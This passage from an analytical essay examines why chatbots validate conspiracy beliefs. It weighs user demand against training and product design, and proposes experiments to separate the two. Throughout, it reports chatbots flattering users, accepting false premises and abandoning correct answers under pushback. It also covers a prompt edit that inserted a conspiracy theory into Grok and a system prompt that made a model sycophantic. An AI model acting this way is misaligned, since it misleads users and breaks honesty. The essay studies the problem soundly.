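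If that account is right, neither users' approval nor leading questions contributed to the incident, because the users had asked about other things and an edited prompt takes effect without any training on ratings. Most of these users hadn't expressed the belief, so this isn't strictly a case of validation. The edit wasn't exactly a design choice either if xAI never approved it, though the company did decide how easily one person could change the prompt. Still, the incident shows that a few lines of text can put a conspiracy theory into a chatbot's answers while its model and its users stay the same.

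### Why companies chose these designs

Changing a chatbot's model, persona or instructions can therefore change how often it validates a false belief, sometimes dramatically. But giving each chatbot the same message controls only for the user's influence during that conversation, not for any influence users had earlier on what the company decided to build.

xAI might have created Grok's Fun Mode because playful answers attracted users, because its staff found them funny, or because it wanted Grok to seem different from its rivals. The audit would have found the same answers whatever the reason. Similarly, a company might make its chatbot warm because it believes users prefer warmth, and the extra errors would then be an indirect result of user preference. That belief might be wrong, since tone alone had no reliable effect on ratings in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues.

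The same uncertainty applies to chatbots that resist conspiracy beliefs. OpenAI may have made GPT-5.2 stricter because of the trouble over the GPT-4o update, because of lawsuits, or because it thought customers would value accuracy. The model's refusals fit all three explanations. FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that companies guard most carefully against racist answers partly to protect their finances, because such answers would provoke a public backlash. If they are right, what the public wants pushes the design towards correcting the user in that case.

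## Does competition force companies to offer agreement?

If a company that corrects its users loses them to a rival, users' preferences determine its design, whatever its staff would like to build. But if nearly all of them would stay, the company could have chosen not to validate conspiracy theories at little cost. The answer depends on whether the man, after hearing that there is no spraying, goes back to his spreadsheet or cancels his subscription.

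Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has 100 million users, and 5% of them ask about conspiracy theories. If correcting those people drives away 2% of them, the company loses 100,000 users, or 0.1% of the total. But suppose the company can only make the chatbot firmer about conspiracy theories by making it more argumentative about everything, including users' essays and quarrels. If that bothers 60% of users and 2% of those leave, the company loses 1.2 million. The number of users lost therefore depends heavily on whether a company can make its chatbot firmer about conspiracy theories without making it more argumentative about other topics.

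### The perverse incentive

Cheng and colleagues found that people rate agreeing answers more highly and are keener to return to the chatbots that give them. They conclude that there has been "little incentive for sycophancy to diminish". The incentive is perverse because the company gets the return visit while somebody else bears the harm, such as the user who stays misinformed. Users can't easily correct this by switching chatbots. According to a summary of the study quoted in *AI Chatbots and Trust* (Schneier, 2026), participants couldn't tell sycophantic answers from objective ones, so a company that made its chatbot more accurate might get no credit for it.

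Other critics give more reasons for companies to flatter users. Eisikovits and Turner, in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, suggest that people may also tell a friendly chatbot more about themselves, which gives the company more data. Psychiatric Times' *Why do chatbots make so many mistakes* says that sycophancy serves companies' profits and can promote conspiracy theories, among other things, in vulnerable users. Georgetown Law expects few firms to adopt remedies for sycophancy on their own, because doing so may conflict with how they make money.

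Schneier calls sycophancy a design decision that companies make for profit, and says that nothing about the technology requires it. But the more strictly profit dictates a decision, the less freedom any one company has to make a different one. A baker who didn't charge for bread, for example, would soon go out of business. Schneier would presumably answer that governments should regulate chatbots, since he compares them with social media, which he thinks governments should have regulated. If a rule against sycophancy applied to every company, none could win customers by flattering them more than its rivals did.

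The argument is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is ratings and stated intentions from paid participants, who never had to switch companies. Schneier also says that all the leading chatbots are sycophantic. A shared commercial pressure would explain that, but so would the companies' similar training methods and data. The pressure evidently allows some differences in effort, since Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has done the most public work on sycophancy among the leading companies.

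### Williams on profit and accuracy

The best-known argument on the other side comes from Daniel Williams, whose theory of rationalizations explains why publishers supply justifications for what people already want to believe. He expects chatbots to do something closer to the opposite. *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, published on his blog Conspicuous Cognition in March 2026, argues that social media took influence away from experts and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

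Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) sets out the commercial argument, which it credits to Williams and the journalist Dylan Matthews. A social media company sells attention, so it earns more from a flat-Earth video than from an astrophysics lecture if the video draws more viewers. An AI company mainly sells useful work. Law firms won't pay for a model that gets case law wrong, however entertaining its mistakes are, and neither banks nor consultancies will pay for similar errors. The company therefore has to build a model that can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones and judge arguments on the evidence, and the same model answers users who ask about chemtrails.

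A company with customers of every opinion would probably annoy more of them than it pleased if its chatbot told everybody that chemtrails were real. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews compares chatbots with mid-twentieth-century American television news, when three networks shared nearly the whole audience. A channel competing with dozens of others gains by being different, but the three networks had little to gain that way, and their coverage converged. Matthews thinks chatbots have a similar effect because they behave much the same way for everyone until a user gives them context.

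Williams also thinks that people take correction better from a chatbot than from an expert, who can seem condescending. In a passage quoted in *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), on the British political blog From Arse to Elbow, he says that language models deliver expert opinion "without such status threats". If he is right, a company loses fewer customers by correcting users than the critics assume.

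Williams's two theories are compatible as long as the market for chatbots stays concentrated. Partisan media can profit from one group's wish to have its beliefs justified. A company that sells the same model to law firms and to people of every political persuasion can't specialise like that. If the market splits into many small products, his earlier theory should apply again.

Some of the evidence for Williams's view is about conspiracy beliefs. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times compared chatbots' responses on political topics with Americans' answers in the Cooperative Election Study survey. The blog From Arse to Elbow quotes him as saying that people who post on social media are more likely than the general population to believe that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism, whereas chatbots "almost never express agreement with these claims". The blog disputes his wider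 finding that chatbots move people towards the political centre, partly because the survey data exaggerated the distance between Democrats and Republicans, but this barely affects the result on conspiracy theories.

But survey questions don't come from users defending a view. In the informal tests mentioned earlier, which Rozado describes in *The Age of AI Flattery*, simulated users pushed back with conspiratorial or implausible claims, and the worst model still gave them some validation in 20% of its replies. A company's chatbot could answer correctly when nobody seems to object but give way to users who do, as the critics' argument predicts.

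### Can a company sell accuracy and agreement at once?

Williams's argument holds only if chatbots' accuracy at work carries over to private conversations. Vox concedes that a company might in principle build a model that is accurate for businesses and comforting for everyone else, but thinks this is hard in practice, because a bit of irrationality or political bias tends to make the model much less useful. It cites Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025 because of a misguided update. Yet in January 2026, when Elon Musk claimed that a woman shot dead by an immigration agent had tried to run people over, Grok's replies to users on X contradicted him.

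Grok is good evidence that an owner can't easily tilt a model towards one political side for all users. A sycophantic model instead favors whichever side the user is on, and researchers have produced this bias without damaging much else. For example, Naveed and Fain made GPT-5.4-mini sycophantic with a system prompt that left its general knowledge intact, so a business that tested the model with ordinary exam questions wouldn't notice.

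A law firm might notice that a model is too agreeable when it accepts a lawyer's wrong guess about a precedent. Businesses therefore have a reason to pay for a model that disagrees when it should. But a company can give its consumer app and its business product different instructions at low cost, so this part of Williams's argument seems weaker than the rest. Business customers make it profitable to build a model that can identify the chemtrail theory as false, but they don't ensure that the consumer version will keep saying so when a user disagrees.

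Vox suggests that a company struggling to win business customers might decide to "sycophancy-max", using the same tactics as social media to keep ordinary users engaged. Its rivals would then have to decide whether to follow. The blog From Arse to Elbow argues that the commercial pressure already exists, since people won't use a tool that keeps telling them they are wrong. It offers this as one explanation for why chatbots don't move people further towards the centre, and compares the problem with public health campaigns on vaccines and diet, where many people distrust expertise.

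Williams accepts that sycophancy and personalisation can introduce real biases, but he expects chatbots to remain much more reliable than most of the sources people would otherwise use. He may well be right, but a chatbot could be more accurate than social media and still validate more conspiracy theories than its company needs it to.

### Advertising

Companies are changing what they sell, which is the most direct reply to Williams. According to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), Microsoft, Google and Amazon had already put advertisements in AI products when OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test them in the free version of ChatGPT. Brady and Finkel report in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that hundreds of millions of people could see the ChatGPT advertisements by February. Within six weeks, OpenAI had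 more than 600 advertisers and was earning from them at a rate of over $100 million a year.

Brady and Finkel expect a company that earns more when people stay longer to make many small decisions in favour of whatever keeps them there, and they think that challenging people rarely does. They argue that Facebook didn't set out to polarise America when it began sorting posts by popularity in 2009. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, but Brady and Finkel think this misses the point, because they don't expect an advertiser to alter a reply.

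Advertising does create a different incentive from subscriptions. Someone who pays a fixed monthly fee costs the company a little more with each extra message, whereas someone who sees advertisements can bring in more money by staying. But Brady and Finkel base their prediction on social media and don't report any change in ChatGPT's answers after the advertisements arrived. Advertising also can't have caused the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which came nine months before the announcement, so companies can feel pressure to please people even without advertisers.

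Brady and Finkel also point out that the chatbots that talked people out of conspiracy theories were instructed to challenge those beliefs. The researchers who wrote the instructions didn't have to worry about losing customers.

Lawsuits, however, may discourage sycophancy. Matthews thinks the risk of having to pay large sums to people harmed by it is encouraging companies to train their models to be less sycophantic. He admits that sycophancy is the main reason to doubt his optimism, but he suspects that the worst cases involve a minority of users after very long conversations. Liability probably protects users with delusions more than believers in chemtrails, who would struggle to prove in court that a chatbot's agreement had injured them.

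### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 was the closest thing to a public test of what happens when a company takes agreement away. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, and many people attached to the older model's warm, agreeable manner protested. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The model came back only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Eisikovits and Turner say Sam Altman had to acknowledge that OpenAI had botched the launch.

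OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, an agreeable model, with GPT-5, which was readier to push back, and customers made the company retreat within a day. This seems to support the demand-side view, but the retreat was only partial. GPT-5 stayed the default, and people who wanted GPT-4o had to pay and select it.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that feedback from people who liked it had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI removed GPT-4o on 13 February. Three days earlier, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people trying to recreate the model for themselves. OpenAI still offered it to developers through its API, which presumably helped these users. GPT-5.1 was soon removed from ChatGPT too, on 11 March,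 according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

The 0.1% figure understates the protesters' share of the users who had a choice. If one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT, for instance, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those able to select GPT-4o. Because the protesters were paying customers, OpenAI also had more to lose from them than from the same number of free users. Even 2% is far from a majority, though, and OpenAI evidently decided that disappointing them was acceptable.

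OpenAI says it also used the feedback to improve ChatGPT's personality, strengthen its support for creative ideas, and give users more control over how it responds. We therefore can't tell from the 0.1% figure how many people would have wanted GPT-4o if its successors had stayed as cold as GPT-5 had seemed in August. Competition, or at least the fear of losing customers, seems able to force a company to make its chatbot warm. It is much less clear that customers demanded validation. OpenAI says they missed GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth, and a user can miss a friendly tone or a good writing partner without wanting support for a false belief.

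ChatGPT's growth doesn't settle whether competition forces companies to offer agreement. It had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, so a stricter model than GPT-4o clearly didn't drive the public away. But nobody knows how many people would have joined if ChatGPT had stayed as agreeable as before. If OpenAI lost 20 million users over that time because of stricter answers, the total would otherwise have reached 1.22 billion, and outsiders couldn't have detected the loss. OpenAI also changed the product repeatedly in those months, partly to make it warmer, and many newcomers had probably never used GPT-4o. Even a precise count of the people who left wouldn't show how many left because ChatGPT had contradicted them about a conspiracy theory.

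### Choosing a personality

OpenAI's changes after the protest included settings that let people choose a base style, such as Friendly, and adjust qualities like warmth and enthusiasm. These settings seem to leave the decision to the user. If the man selects Friendly and then gets a sympathetic answer about secret spraying, OpenAI could say that he chose that kind of answer.

A user who chooses ChatGPT's "Friendly" setting is asking for a tone. OpenAI decided how that setting changes the answers, and the user can't know whether it makes ChatGPT more likely to accept a false premise. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, instructing a model to be warm was sometimes enough to make it less accurate. They didn't test ChatGPT's settings, and OpenAI may have built them to avoid the problem. But if it hasn't, OpenAI is still mostly responsible, because someone who picks a friendly manner hasn't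 agreed to be misled. A user who chose a setting labelled "Agree with me even when I'm wrong" would bear far more of the responsibility.

The settings people choose would be useful evidence of their preferences if tone and agreement were separate settings. If most people turned up the warmth, that would only confirm that they like warmth. A better test would let people choose between a friendly chatbot that corrects mistakes and a friendly one that doesn't. Even then, many people would probably keep whichever default the company picked.

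Tone settings could also weaken the argument that competition forces companies to offer agreement. A company that fears losing users who loved GPT-4o can offer them a warmer voice without changing what the chatbot says about conspiracy theories. If tone and content can be separated as easily in practice as in theory, companies cannot use the protest of August 2025 to justify validating those theories.

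### Companionship, work and factual questions

The protest over GPT-4o came largely from people who had become attached to it, so it is evidence about people who use chatbots for company. They may feel hurt when a chatbot's manner changes, much as they would if a friend turned cold. Agreement is part of what they value, and the chatbot's mistakes may never become obvious to them.

Williams's argument is strongest for chatbots used at work, where mistakes have noticeable consequences. A bank can check the chatbot's figures, and a programmer quickly finds out whether the code runs. But a manager who enjoys praise for a bad business plan may take some time to discover the problem.

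Factual questions fall in between. Matthews cites an internal OpenAI study which found that people use ChatGPT to ask questions about half the time, rather than to produce writing or complete a task. People who ask about train times or recipes soon learn whether the answers were right, which gives the company a reason to be accurate. Someone who asks about chemtrails is also asking a factual question but never finds out, so the company has as little to lose by wrongly agreeing with them as it does by wrongly agreeing with a lonely user.

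On X, people often publicly ask Grok to check someone else's post. Vox describes a study of more than 1.6 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity. The two chatbots agreed in most cases and diverged strongly in only a small fraction. When accessed through its developer interface, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests demand for accuracy, but users may welcome it less when someone checks their own posts. A person who asks about an opponent's claim may hope to hear that it is false, and an accurate answer will satisfy that hope whenever the opponent is wrong.

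The three markets matter more because they share a product. ChatGPT serves all of them, often for the same person on the same day, so a change OpenAI makes to please people who want company can also affect its answers about chemtrails.

### Chatbots for people who distrust the mainstream

Believers who dislike being corrected don't have to use ChatGPT. Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, has offered its own chatbot, Arya, and American influencers have promoted Uncensored AI. If a company lost customers by correcting them, these products would be the most likely to gain them.

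The existence of chatbots built to confirm conspiracy beliefs shows only that somebody expects to find a market. The number of regular users is much better evidence of demand, especially the number who previously used a mainstream chatbot. These products should be fairly cheap to build, because a small company can add its own instructions to a large company's model, and several leading models promoted conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told them to. If they still attracted few users, that would suggest that few believers care enough about confirmation to switch. It could also mean that ChatGPT already agrees with them often enough, or that people don't want to give up a chatbot that is better at everything else.

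Grok is a less extreme case, but far better known. Its owner has strong political views, and Burn-Murdoch found that it guides people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek lean towards the centre-left. Grok would be a natural starting point if chatbots were going to divide the public as partisan newspapers do, but in the fact-checking study that Vox describes, it judged posts from Republican accounts inaccurate more often than those from Democratic ones. Matthews notes that its answers about the shooting displeased many of the conservatives who had come to the discussion through Musk. They could complain or ignore it, but the other leading chatbots would have given much the same answers.

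## Studies that could separate the explanations

A study could separate the three explanations by changing one factor and keeping the others the same. The explanations lead to different predictions for four such changes.

| What changes | Users' wish for confirmation is the cause | Training and product choices are the cause | Leading questions and ordinary model behaviour are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
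| The company stops rewarding approval | Validation falls, and believers complain or leave | Validation falls, and most believers stay | Validation hardly changes |
| Users ask neutral questions | Believers press on until the chatbot agrees | Approval-trained models still validate more than others | Validation falls sharply in every model |
| Believers replace sceptics as users | Believers rate corrections lower | Both groups get the same answers to the same messages | Answers differ only because the groups word their questions differently |
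| Users can switch chatbots freely | Believers move to one that agrees | Most believers keep the one they started with | Most believers stay, and wording still predicts the answers |

Under both the user-preference view and the design view, a chatbot would validate conspiracy beliefs less if the company stopped rewarding it for users' approval. The views differ on whether believers would then leave, so researchers would have to observe users as well as experiment on the model.

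### Two causes at once

Suppose researchers ask two versions of a model neutral and leading questions about conspiracy theories. The model's company trained the "truth-constrained" version to stick to the evidence and the other to win users' approval. These invented figures show how often each version validates the theories.

| Version | Neutral questions | Leading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-constrained | 5% | 15% |
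| Approval-trained | 20% | 60% |

The lowest and highest rates are 55 points apart. Leading wording alone adds 10 points, and approval training alone adds 15. The other 30 points appear only when a leading question meets an approval-trained model:

60 − 5 − 10 − 15 = 30

Sharing those 30 points equally gives 25 points to wording and 30 to training. But equal sharing is only a convention, and it doesn't predict the effect of removing one cause. Starting from 60%, neutral wording would cut validation by 40 points and truth-constrained training would cut it by 45. These cuts add up to 85 points, more than the whole difference, because both include the 30 points that need both causes. Wording and training can therefore each account for most of the validation, so there is no single answer to which one drives it.

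The 30 points also depend on measuring the effects in percentage points rather than multiples. Leading wording triples the rate in both versions, and approval training quadruples it for both kinds of question. Multiplied together, the two effects explain the full rise from 5% to 60% (5% × 3 × 4 = 60%), with no remainder to divide between them.

The 25 points attributed to wording don't measure a wish for confirmation, since few people in Leung and Urminsky's research said they had chosen a search term to confirm what they believed. Part of the effect of training might reflect users' wishes, because a model trained for approval learns from their ratings. To measure the wish for confirmation, researchers could ask people beforehand which answer they hoped for, or let them choose between an answer that corrects their belief and one that validates it.

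### What tests of real models suggest

Bhattacharjee and colleagues have come closest to filling in such a table. They sent 3,298 fixed messages from invented users to 14 models and varied how open the user sounded to disagreement. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who sounded closed to disagreement and 14.0% from users who sounded open. The overall rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. In the Claude models that hardly ever agreed inappropriately, the user's openness made little difference, and the effect was sometimes slightly reversed. As in the invented table, a cue from the user seems to matter most in a model already inclined to agree. But the 14 models differ in much more than their training signal, and sounding closed to disagreement isn't the same as asking a leading question.

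Different stages of training may have different effects. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, ranging from base models, which had only learned to continue text, to finished products. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B".

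The researchers measured how far the model's own answer led the suggested one, and how much the user's claim reduced that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the reduction is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the user's answer 5%. Its lead is the natural logarithm of 90/5, or about 2.9, so a reduction of 2 won't make it switch. If the probabilities were 60% and 30%, the lead would be only about 0.7, and the same reduction would be enough.

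Every base model already gave some weight to claims in the question, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. Later training made the models much more confident in their answers, so they often changed those answers less even when they gave the claim just as much weight. This supports the view that going along with a user's premise is partly ordinary model behaviour. It may also explain why a single leading question about chemtrails often doesn't change a model's answer, since the model is probably very confident in it.

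The results were different in conversation. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every later version gave them up more often than its base model did. In the Tülu-3 family, models gave up correct answers most often after training on example conversations, and less often after the preference training that followed. So a study that removed only the approval signal could miss part of what training contributes. Yao and colleagues mainly tested small models, checked only the letter of each answer and allowed only one reply from the user, so a long argument about a conspiracy theory might have a different result.

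### Replaying real conversations

In a replay study, a company would take real conversations about conspiracy theories, cut each one off after a user message, and have two models write the next reply. If the models differed only in their training signal, any consistent difference in validation would come from that signal. Researchers could also sort the messages into leading and neutral ones, since the overall validation rate depends on the mix. In the invented table, the approval-trained model would validate 24% of the time if one message in ten were leading, and 40% if half were.

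OpenAI already has most of the tools for such a study. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers had unreleased or newer models write new replies to conversations people had had with an earlier model, then compared the rate of misbehaviour in those replies with the rate after release. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

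Those models differed in many ways besides their training signal, so the comparison predicts a new model's behaviour without explaining it. The replay also produces only one reply, and the man's next question would depend on that reply, so the method would miss a conversation that becomes a little more slanted with every turn. And since no user reacts to the new replies, the method can't test what users want.

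Outsiders can run a rougher version. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of them and predicted the real rates of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models to within a factor of about three on average. They also replayed 10,000 prompts through 15 models from four companies. Their list of 19 kinds of misbehaviour has no category for sycophancy or conspiracy beliefs, though someone else could add one.

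The rarity of conversations about conspiracy theories might be a bigger obstacle. If they made up one in a thousand conversations, a sample of 100,000 would contain 100 of them. Validation rates of 10% and 20% would then mean 10 and 20 answers, and such a small difference could easily mislead. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations also had at most two user messages, so they would reveal little about people who argue back.

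### Letting believers switch

To test what believers want, researchers could randomly assign each one a default chatbot for several months and let them switch to a second chatbot with one click. One chatbot would reliably correct conspiracy theories, and the other would behave like an ordinary commercial product. Both chatbots would be equally warm and good at everything else.

Suppose 30% of the people who started with the correcting chatbot switched away, compared with 25% of those who started with the ordinary one. The corrections would then have driven away about 5% of believers, and a company could probably accept that loss. A gap of 40 points would be strong evidence that believers want confirmation and that companies lose users to competitors by refusing it.

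*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial that could serve as a template. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that differed in how strongly they sought a personal relationship with the user. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. The researchers varied this trait by applying different strengths of a steering vector, a pattern that pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. They first checked with 297 other people that the trait increased steadily with the vector's strength and that the text stayed coherent. The same technique might let researchers vary how much a chatbot agrees with users without changing its warmth.

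A trial with believers would be harder to interpret. Someone who asks about chemtrails twice in three months will probably switch chatbots for a reason unrelated to chemtrails, so the researchers would need to record what happened just before each switch. People also keep defaults out of habit, so staying doesn't prove they are content. The researchers could have everyone try both chatbots at the end and choose again. The most distrustful believers might never enrol, and it would be hard to justify giving anyone a chatbot that validates conspiracy beliefs more than the products already on sale.

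Even a clear result would show only whether believers prefer validation, not whether that preference shaped the training of today's chatbots.

### Removing one reward

A company could train the same model twice, once with a reward based on users' feedback and once without it, and ask both versions the same questions about conspiracy theories. If the version without the reward validated conspiracy beliefs much less, the reward would be one cause of the validation. If it validated them only slightly less, supporters of the design explanation would have to point to other choices, such as the example conversations or the persona.

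The GPT-4o update shows why it is hard to keep "all else the same", because OpenAI introduced the feedback reward alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Testing every combination of the three would take eight models (2 × 2 × 2), and removing the feedback reward might have a much larger effect with some combinations of the other two changes than with others.

Removing one reward from training also changes how much influence the others have. Taking the feedback reward out of GPT-4o's training would stop the model from learning what users approve of, but it would also restore the influence of the primary signal. Replacing the feedback reward with an unrelated one of equal weight would help to separate these effects.

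*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a similar experiment on two small models. Researchers trained the models against sycophancy with 1,000 pairs of trivia answers, and trained control copies on neutral pairs. The anti-sycophancy training cut sycophancy from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. This shows that a new training signal can reduce sycophancy, but not that users' approval caused it.

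Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed only the automated judge's criteria, and the gap between their paired models grew from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 2.95 after 1,000. A short experiment could therefore underestimate the effect of a training signal. They also examined human ratings but didn't train any models on them, so their results don't show how much sycophancy training on those ratings produces.

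### Updates and rollbacks

Companies often change their models, so researchers could compare answers before and after each change. These comparisons are most useful when most of the model stays the same. For example, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has the same base model as Llama 3.1 70B but newer training on top, and *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports roughly a tenfold drop in sycophancy from 3.1 to 3.3. This is good evidence that the later training matters, though Meta may have changed many parts of it.

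Withdrawals of a commercial chatbot are harder to interpret. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt just before it restored the older model, so comparing the week before with the week after would mix the effects of the two changes. Users who had read about the flattery may also have begun testing for it. The gradual release of the update over two days might have been more useful, because some users briefly had the new version while others had the old one. If OpenAI chose at random who got it first, the two groups would be comparable.

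Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a model was in use than between one model and the next, partly because of updates to the system prompt. Outsiders may not know when these updates happen. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that ChatGPT-5's pattern of good and bad behaviour in API tests completely reversed between mid-August and early October 2025, although the model's name stayed the same. GPT-4o's behaviour was roughly unchanged over the same period.

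### Data that only companies have

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published any of these four studies on conspiracy beliefs. Companies are much better placed than outside researchers to run them. OpenAI, for example, has the conversations, the ratings of individual answers, the results of its trials on small groups of users and records of which users came back. It also knows how much weight each reward had and when each system prompt changed. In May 2025 it promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to improve its trials, but it didn't announce a comparison of the update with and without the feedback reward.

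Donated conversations are a poor substitute for a company's own logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on about 391,000 messages, but they come from only 19 people, and around half of those people's logs involved pseudoscientific theories. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8% were with GPT-5, too few to establish a difference between the models. A company could use its own logs to settle whether the models differ, and it could let independent researchers run the analysis without releasing anybody's messages.

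### Compared with what?

Comparing two chatbots is a sensible way to find out why they validate conspiracy beliefs, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot leaves its user better or worse informed. That depends on what the user would otherwise have read or whom they would have asked. Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the choice of comparison can turn an apparent harm into a benefit.

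Tappin takes the experiments by Cheng and colleagues as an example. In one, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people who have quarrelled with someone wouldn't otherwise consult such an adviser. They might talk to a friend or spouse, who could be even quicker to take their side than the agreeing chatbot was. Tappin accepts that the study is a good test of more against less sycophantic AI, but he objects to treating the result as a measure of the harm chatbots do compared with having no chatbots.

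*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares a more sycophantic chatbot with both an ordinary chatbot and a control group. In one analysis, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot moved away from the side they had been leaning towards, relative to the control group. The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect in either direction. It therefore looks harmful compared with the ordinary chatbot, because it lacks that chatbot's moderating influence, but roughly neutral compared with the control group.

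Experiments on conspiracy beliefs face the same problem. In *Just the Facts*, the control group talked to a chatbot about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. This compares a debunking conversation with no information about the theory. In the study of the Kirk shooting, Costello and colleagues also gave a quarter of the participants a fact sheet, which is a more demanding comparison. But in the days after a shooting, a suspicious person is more likely to scroll through social media than read a fact sheet, so a further group could spend the same few minutes with their usual sources.

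Whether a chatbot increases people's exposure to validation depends on what they would have done without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot validates conspiracy theories in response to 20% of questions about them, a believers' forum does so for 90% and web searches for 10%. If people would otherwise have taken 20% of their questions to the forum and 50% to a search engine, and dropped the other 30%, they would have met validation for 23% of the questions, so the chatbot would slightly reduce their exposure. But chatbots make it easy to ask about a passing suspicion, so people might have dropped more of the questions without one. If they would have dropped 60%, and taken only 10% to the forum and 30% to a search engine, the figure would be 12%, and the same chatbot would increase their exposure.

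Nobody knows the real proportions for conspiracy beliefs. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as diaries of how people spend their time and experiments in which they stop using a service for a while. If believers gave up chatbots for a month, researchers could record whether they took their questions to a forum, a search engine or a friend, or didn't ask them at all. The answer may not hold for long, because those alternatives change as more people use chatbots; a friend asked about chemtrails, for example, may now put the question to ChatGPT.
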